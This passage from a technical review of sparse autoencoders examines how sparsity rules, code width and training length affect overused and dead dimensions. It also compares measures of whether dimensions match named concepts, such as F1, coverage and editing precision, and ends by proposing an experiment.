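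Broad concepts can also persist when a code is widened, depending partly on the method. Choi and colleagues compared CLIP codes with 3,072 dimensions and an L0 of 32 with codes four times as wide and an L0 of 128, so the mean frequency was about 1% in both. The ReLU and TopK dimensions for golden retrievers kept almost the same direction in the wider codes. With the method that has no encoder, the single retriever dimension in the narrower code corresponded to six more specific ones in the wider code, for features such as fur, tails and puppies.

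Many public codes change width and L0 together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK codes with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ at the same width for five of its seven models, which would allow a clean test of sparsity level. For the other two, the code with $k = 100$ is also four times as wide, so its dimensions fire half as often on average, even though twice as many fire on each input. So far, *Qwen-Scope* covers dead dimensions but not overused ones in its account of training. It reports that with an auxiliary loss, almost all the codes had a negligible number of dead dimensions.

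### Training length

There is less evidence on training length. Sun and colleagues saw the number of dense dimensions in their TopK codes level off early, which suggests that more training does not remove them. *Jumping Ahead* trained every code on 8 billion tokens and checked that the training curves had flattened, so its ranking of rules is unlikely to reflect unequal progress. Anthropic's comparison is less secure on this point because its researchers had spent more effort tuning the ReLU codes than the TopK and Gated ones. None of these results shows whether much longer training would change which inputs make a dense dimension fire, even if the number of dense dimensions stayed the same.

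### The rules side by side

Sparsity rules do not rank consistently by how many dead dimensions they produce. *Jumping Ahead* found few in JumpReLU and TopK codes, using a cutoff of one firing in 10 million tokens. But among the six public Gemma 2 2B codes that Chen and colleagues compared, the JumpReLU code had the largest share of dead dimensions and the Gated code the smallest. Auxiliary losses, width and the size of the test sample probably matter as much as the rule.

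| Rule | Dense dimensions | Dead dimensions | Reconstruction | Strength of evidence on density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Few above 1%; no count above 10% found | 26% in a Gemma 2 2B code | Worse than Gated and TopK at similar L0 | Weak: one preliminary comparison by Anthropic |
| Gated | Fewest above 10%; mixed results at 1% | 8% in a Gemma 2 2B code | Worse than JumpReLU at equal L0 | Moderate: two studies find fewer than with TopK |
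| TopK | More than Gated; increases with $k$ | Few with an auxiliary loss, but 13% in a Gemma 2 2B code | Equal to or slightly worse than JumpReLU at equal L0 | Moderate: two studies, with different cutoffs |
| BatchTopK | No measurement found | Almost none in one study, 23% in a Gemma 2 2B code | Higher error than sparsemax at every width in one study, without matched L0 | None found |
| JumpReLU | More than Gated above 10%; as many as TopK or fewer | Few in *Jumping Ahead*, 29% in a Gemma 2 2B code | Best or equal best of three rules at equal L0 | Moderate: one large study, three layers of one model |
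| Sparsemax | Histogram only; no count found | No count found | Lowest error in one study, without matched L0 | Weak: indirect evidence from classification |
| Sparse coding without an encoder | No measurement found | Almost none | Similar to autoencoders at matched L0 | None on real models; artificial data shows fewer excess firings |

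## Whether reducing overuse preserves grounding

Lowering L0 and penalising frequency both reduce the number of dense dimensions, but neither method uses information about concepts. The maximum activation frequency falls whether merged concepts separate or a well-grounded dimension breaks into fragments, so distinguishing the two cases requires a direct measure of grounding. Several such measures give conflicting results on whether a sparser code is better.

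### Scoring the match with named concepts

The strictest score is the highest F1 that any single dimension achieves for a named concept. The dimension should be chosen on one set of inputs and scored on another, since the best of 32,768 dimensions will score too high on the sample used to choose it. This score suits a reader who wants to tell from one dimension whether a concept is present.

A code may still contain a concept that gets a low score. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU dimension can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's inputs from all others. If the concept instead counts as present only when several dimensions all fire, each dimension can exclude a different group of unwanted inputs. With enough suitable dimensions, this works exactly, provided that no other input lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region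 without dents or holes that contains the concept.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the F1 of a small set of dimensions. They rank dimensions by individual F1 for the concept, take the top $N$ and require all of them to fire. They vary $N$, up to 20 on real data, and record the best F1 and the smallest set that reaches it.

A small set of dimensions can score well even if every dimension in it merges concepts. Suppose each concept is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and a dimension fires whenever any of ten concepts, including violins, is present. Its F1 for violins is 0.19. If a second dimension also merges ten concepts but shares only violins with the first, requiring both to fire raises the F1 to 0.73. Adding a third dimension of the same kind raises it to 0.97. A study of concept degeneracy therefore needs scores for single dimensions as well as for sets.

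Coverage compares directions instead of firings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* takes its named concepts from a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts human-labelled concepts from an image and then classifies the image from those concepts alone. Each concept $c$ has a direction $v_c$ in activation space. To compute coverage, one rebuilds $v_c$ as a sum of the autoencoder's decoder directions, with no negative weights and a penalty on the total weight. If $\hat v_c$ is the result, then

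$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_c \|\hat v_c\|_2^2}{\sum_c \|v_c\|_2^2}.$$

Merged dimensions can have perfect coverage too. For example, if a concept has direction $(1, 0)$ and two dimensions have directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each dimension has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the concept, but their sum points exactly in the concept's direction.

Coverage can even be higher for an untrained code than for a trained one. On DINOv2 activations for ImageNet photographs, a trained TopK autoencoder had a coverage of 0.01, while one with random weights had 0.87. Random directions are spread widely, so some combination of them comes close to almost any concept. The trained code did far better on other measures. A linear map from its dimensions explained 77% of the variance in the bottleneck model's concept values, compared with 27% for the random code. Coverage is therefore useful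 only alongside measures on which random codes score poorly.

None of these scores shows what happens when someone changes a dimension. The earlier example of a dimension for animals whose decoder direction had absorbed part of the direction for dogs had an F1 of 1, and only an intervention would expose the fault. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, propose a score for interventions on models that generate images. They edit the model's activations to change one attribute, such as smiling, and use classifiers to measure how much every attribute changes in the image. Their editing precision ratio is

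$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average change in the target attribute's classifier score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change across the other attributes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An edit that changes everything equally has a ratio of 1.

### Sparser codes can match concepts less well

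In *Concept Cones*, only one of these scores was better in sparser TopK codes, which suggests that overuse is not the main obstacle to grounding. The study used two image collections, ImageNet and CUB (a set of bird photographs). Coverage, F1 and the linear predictions improved as more dimensions fired per image, while geometric alignment was better when fewer fired. Geometric alignment measures agreement between directions by finding the concept direction most similar to each dimension's own and averaging these similarities over all dimensions.

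This comparison computes F1 separately for each image. Each dimension is first assigned to the concept whose values correlate most with its own. The 20 most active dimensions for an image are then translated into concepts and compared with the bottleneck model's 20 most active concepts. This procedure may account for some of the improvement in denser codes. With the study's default settings, a code for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 1,536 dimensions, of which about eight fire on an image. Eight active dimensions can match at most eight of the 20 concepts, which limits F1 to 0.57. With 16 active dimensions, the limit is 0.89. However, the reported scores for the study's trained codes are all below 0.18, so this limit is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

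The fall in geometric alignment also has more than one possible cause. Dimensions may have merged, or more of them may represent things that the human labels leave out. The experiment shows that the code as a whole can carry more information about the labelled concepts while its individual directions resemble them less. Widening the code had a similar effect, improving coverage and linear prediction but modestly reducing alignment and F1. A code about twice as wide as the activation vector gave the best compromise.

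Which sparsity rule does better can also depend on the measure. On the bird photographs, ReLU codes had far higher coverage than TopK codes with all three vision models, but TopK codes had higher F1. F1 is the better guide here because random codes also have high coverage.

Zhang and colleagues examined single dimensions more closely, using ten classes of photograph and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews as their 15 real concepts. With ReLU codes, 13 of the 15 reached their best F1 with several dimensions. Five dimensions raised F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768 in one comparison, while three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for one-star reviews. The best set also tended to be larger in denser codes, with a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.82 between its size and L0. Each dimension in a dense code fires on many inputs, so it takes several to narrow them down.

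But when Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK codes, 12 of the 15 concepts had their best score with a single TopK dimension. Competition from other dimensions removes some of a TopK dimension's firings, which can make it more selective than a flat boundary allows. The need for several dimensions is therefore partly a property of ReLU. Because of this competition, a good F1 for one TopK dimension also depends on the others, and changing $k$ can alter the dimension's meaning even if its own weights stay the same.

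Very sparse codes had a different problem, which was that they often merged concepts. On artificial data with overlapping concepts, Zhang and colleagues listed the dimensions that fired on every training example of a concept, then found all the inputs on which those dimensions fired together. Two concepts counted as merged if this gave the same set of inputs for both. Near an L0 of 2, 59% of concepts in ReLU codes and 76% in TopK codes were merged. Near an L0 of 64, the set of inputs for about three-quarters of concepts in either kind of code contained no other concept in full. This agrees with the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 mixes concepts. However, the result applies to sets of dimensions, and single dimensions could stay broad even at the higher L0.

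They saw a related progression in 36 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, tested on tokens grouped by first letter. Absorption was common at low L0. For example, a dimension for "st" fired in place of the one for "s". As L0 increased, the chance that a general dimension fired alongside a more specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but by then the general dimension had also become less selective. If recall improves first and precision falls later, the best F1 should lie at an intermediate L0.

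Dimensions rarely matched letters exactly. For each autoencoder and letter, Zhang and colleagues took the least frequent dimension that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. It closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The dimension for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as though it stood for a letter near the start of a word or word part. No value of L0 would make such a dimension match the letter exactly, because the code has learned a related concept that is not on the list of letters.

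### When sparsity only appears to simplify an explanation

A classifier can become sparser without depending on less information. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated images whose inputs were named photographic concepts, such as film grain or heavy vignetting. CLIP's text encoder converted each name into a direction. For each image, the detector computes the similarity to every concept, multiplies each similarity by a gate that selects concepts, and takes a learned weighted sum of the results. A penalty pushes the gates towards zero.

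| Sparsity weight | Active concepts per image | Largest classifier weight | Detection score (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.6 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.88 |
| 0.0003 | 6.7 | 21 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 32 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.84 |

The detection score is mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Moderate sparsity improved it slightly. With the strongest penalty, images had an average of 0.2 active concepts, so at least 80% had none, yet detection was as good as with 73 active concepts. The classifier made up for the smaller gates with larger weights. A gate that is 12% open with a weight of 51 contributes about as much as a fully open gate with a weight of 6. Willi and colleagues conclude that the number of active concepts is only an approximate guide to an explanation's complexity.

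The same could happen in an autoencoder if training can shrink a code value and lengthen the matching decoder column. The dimension would then look less active when firings are counted above a fixed threshold, even though it contributed just as much to the reconstruction. Measuring each value multiplied by the length of its decoder column avoids this problem.

The selected concepts also varied between training runs. At the sparsity weight with the best detection score, two runs shared roughly 12 of their top 30 concepts, or about 24% of the combined list. A sparse list of named concepts can therefore be easy to read and still be one of many that would have worked equally well. The experiment shows that task performance can't replace a grounding score. Because it measured detection rather than agreement with human labels for the concepts, it does not show that stronger sparsity made any concept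 less accurate.

### Frequent dimensions that match a concept

A dimension also does not need a low activation frequency to be well grounded. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for frequent dimensions that respond mainly to one language. They used text in 15 languages and TopK codes for every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. A dimension qualified if, in one language, it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples, and if its activation frequency was less than half as high in every other language. Of about two million dimensions, 540 qualified.

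The 10% cutoff applies to text in one language, so these dimensions need not be dense in a mixed collection. If the 15 languages supply equal numbers of tokens, a dimension that fires on 10% of Thai tokens and nowhere else has an overall frequency of 0.67%, and one that fires on every Thai token has a frequency of only 6.7%. In a Thai corpus, that second dimension would be dense and its firing would add no information, but it would still be associated with Thai.

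A dimension's F1, like its frequency, depends on whether we count tokens or sentences. A dimension that fires on 10% of Thai tokens with perfect precision has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18 as a detector of Thai tokens. If it fires at least once in 98% of Thai sentences and never in other sentences, its F1 as a detector of Thai sentences is 0.99. We should use the sentence-level score for a dimension that represents a property of the whole text, such as its language.

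However, the selection rule is looser than this ideal case. A dimension could fire on 10% of Thai tokens and 4% of tokens in every other language and still qualify as Thai. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 80% of 40-token sentences (about the average length here) in other languages. Some dimensions do have wider meanings, such as one that qualified as Turkish but also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one that fired strongly on Bulgarian word parts.

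Andrylie and colleagues therefore tested the dimensions in groups. They identified a text's language by counting how often each language's dimensions fired across all layers and choosing the language with the highest count. This method performed slightly worse than fastText, a standard tool for the task, and much better than a similar method that used the model's own neurons. In Gemma 2, the autoencoder method had no such clear advantage over neurons.

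Suppressing a language's group of dimensions made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages, apart from an irregular pattern for English. Strengthening the group could make the model write in the chosen language, but too much produced incoherent text. Together with the identification test, these results are good evidence that the groups represent languages, but weaker evidence that each of the 540 dimensions does so individually.

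*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* argues that concept explanations of CLIP do not need sparsity. CLIP spreads information over many directions, so the paper's method allows many concepts to be active and ranks them to explain each prediction. On average, an image activated 490 of the 4,751 named concepts. The median concept was active on just under 10% of images, the usual cutoff for calling a concept dense, so nearly half of the concepts would count as dense.

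The study tested whether the ranking identifies concepts that matter by removing the ten with the largest contributions to the predicted class. This changed the prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when ten random concepts were removed. A gap is expected because a class's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, so removing the ten largest lowers it more than removing any other ten. The prediction stayed the same for the other 83% of images, which suggests that ten concepts leave out much of the basis for the decision.

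The argument holds for naming, because a reader does not need rare firings to work out what a dimension stands for if its name is fixed in advance. But the dimension may still fire on inputs that don't match its name. The top concepts for photographs of the sea included a hammock, and those for cardinals included a pack of dholes (wild dogs). The study's only numerical check of single concepts against human labels used one species of bird. For "a blue-gray body", the most active part of the image lay on the bird in 97% of photographs, compared with 2% for "a red face", which the species lacks. Two hand-picked concepts are too few to show how well the other 4,749 match their names.

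### Training with concept labels

If the aim is to match named concepts, training can use the names directly. A concept bottleneck model, in the joint version that *Concept Cones* used as its reference, minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_c \Big[-y_c \ln \hat y_c - (1-y_c)\ln(1-\hat y_c)\Big].$$

The first term is the error in the final classification. In the second, $y_c$ is 1 if a human labelled concept $c$ as present and 0 if not, and $\hat y_c$ is the model's estimated probability that it is present. An SAE could add the second term to its reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, with one dimension reserved for each labelled concept.

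This term discourages merging because it penalizes a dimension whenever it fires when its own concept is absent. Of the two earlier dimensions with a frequency of 0.65, one merges ten concepts and the other represents a single common concept. Suppose the merged dimension is labeled with one of its ten concepts, and firing corresponds to an estimate of 0.9 and silence to 0.1. The dimension is then wrong on 55% of all inputs, each of which adds $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, to the loss.

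| Dimension | Activation frequency | Quadratic frequency penalty, $\nu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ | Average label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten merged concepts | 0.65 | 4.9 | 1.32 |
| One common concept | 0.65 | 4.9 | 0.11 |

The frequency penalty is the same for both dimensions, but the label loss is twelve times as high for the merged one. The label loss also counteracts absorption. If animals appear in 20% of inputs and half of those inputs show dogs, a dimension for animals that does not fire on dogs has a label loss of 0.33, compared with 0.11 if it did.

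Labels for when a dimension should fire don't show whether its decoder direction is correct, though. The animal dimension whose decoder direction contained part of the dog direction fired on exactly the right inputs, so its label loss would be as low as possible. Training has to constrain the direction as well to correct that fault.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* constrains only the directions. It starts each concept's direction at CLIP's embedding of the concept's name and minimises

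$$\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2 + \lambda L_{\text{recon}},$$

where the $m$ columns of $\Phi$ are the embeddings of the names, the columns of $A$ are the learned directions, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The first term keeps each direction near its name. The second, $L_{\text{recon}}$, measures how far the class probabilities computed from the concepts depart from CLIP's own.

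The two terms conflict. With the first alone, accuracy was close to zero. With the second alone, accuracy was slightly higher than with both, but the directions drifted from their names. A large $\lambda$ also brought unrelated concepts into the explanations. With both terms, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the embeddings of their names. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation that meaning was preserved, because the embeddings of two different names had an average similarity of 0.69 with each other. A stronger test would check whether each direction is closer to its own name than to any other.

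CASL uses labels later and more lightly. He and colleagues first train an SAE on a diffusion model's activations with the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty, and no concept labels. They then freeze it and learn, for each concept, a linear map from the code $z$ to a change in the activations:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta.$$

The training loss for this map has two terms. One uses CLIP to compare the change in the image with the change between two descriptions, such as "a face" and "a smiling face". The other adds up the differences between the edited and original images, which discourages unnecessary changes. The dimensions with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ become the concept's dimensions, and the final intervention changes only those.

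Because the autoencoder stays frozen, this procedure cannot change how often a dimension activates or separate merged dimensions. It can only find the dimensions most useful for each concept. The editing precision ratio then indicates how cleanly those dimensions control the concept. For smiling, the average ratio was 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best of five image-editing methods. For a big nose it was 1.06, again higher than for any of the five, but barely above the value for an edit that affects everything equally. Noses and smiles differ in how much they vary with other facial features, so the low ratio may reflect the data as much as merged dimensions in the code.

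Concepts without labels are a harder problem, because a code whose dimensions all have names loses whatever the names do not express. Willi and colleagues measured such a loss by using simple linear classifiers to separate real from generated images. The AUC was 0.921 with CLIP's full image representation, 0.893 with the space that CLIP shares between images and text, and 0.834 with the scores for 168 named attributes. In the CLIP study, predictions from 250 randomly chosen concepts agreed with CLIP's own for 69% of images, compared with 93% for the full list of 4,751.

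Information without a name can also enter the named dimensions, since moving a direction away from its name may improve the reconstruction of CLIP's predictions. Adding free dimensions makes this less likely, but the label loss does not apply to them, so they can merge concepts and fire on most inputs, as in an ordinary SAE. Supervised training might therefore improve the average F1 on its own list of concepts without changing the maximum activation frequency, if a free dimension sets that maximum.

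### A fair test

To find out whether reducing overuse preserves grounding, an experiment would have to change one cause of overuse and measure both outcomes on the same codes. The quadratic frequency penalty is a good candidate because it acts on frequency directly. The test could run as follows:

1. Train the same kind of autoencoder on the same activations with several strengths of the penalty, including zero, and repeat each setting from different starting points.
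2. At each strength, train codes with a range of L0 values, and compare those that reconstruct equally well. The rise in the language model's prediction loss is a suitable measure of reconstruction. Report the L0 of each code too, since it may differ.
3. Report the maximum activation frequency twice, once for single dimensions and once after grouping dimensions with nearly the same decoder direction. A fall that disappears after grouping means that the penalty has only split dimensions.
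4. For every concept on a labelled list, choose the best dimension on half of the inputs and compute its F1 on the other half. Count how many concepts share each best dimension, leaving out dimensions that fire independently of the concept.
5. Keep some concepts out of every decision about training, and report their scores separately. For codes trained with labels, these must be concepts whose labels the training never used.

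In the running example, separating ten merged concepts and fragmenting one common concept both lower the maximum frequency, but they have opposite effects on F1. No single result would therefore be enough to show whether reducing overuse preserves grounding.

| Change | Maximum frequency | F1 of the best dimension | Concepts sharing the busiest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ten merged concepts | 0.65 to 0.10 | 0.27 to 1.00 | 10 to 1 |
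| Fragment one common concept into ten | 0.65 to 0.065 | 1.00 to 0.18 | 1 to 1 |

In the second case, the F1 of a small set depends on how its dimensions are combined. If the ten fragments never fire together, requiring several of them to fire will detect nothing, but counting the concept as present when any of them fires would recover it completely. Reporting F1 under both rules would distinguish a concept that has spread over several dimensions from one that the code has lost.

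The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of score. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule describing what activates the dimension for "b" in Gemma. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the same task but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, because the narrower test left out many of the tokens that contradict it. A grounding test should therefore draw its negative examples from ordinary text as well as from the other concepts on the list.

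No study described so far meets all of these conditions. Smith and colleagues came closest on the training side because they changed only the penalty, but they judged the result by automated interpretability scores instead of named concepts. *Concept Cones* and the study by Zhang and colleagues came closest on grounding, because both varied sparsity and compared codes with human labels. However, both let reconstruction vary too, and neither measured maximum activation frequency. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 over more than 100 labelled tasks, but they did not track the most frequently active dimension either. Chen and colleagues matched L0 only roughly and changed the whole training method.

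A first version of the experiment could use the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, which would require few resources. A penalty strict enough to keep every dimension's firing rate below 10% would lower the best possible F1 for the most common features in that data. If the scores for rarer features also rose, the experiment would show how much the penalty separates merged concepts for each common concept it damages.
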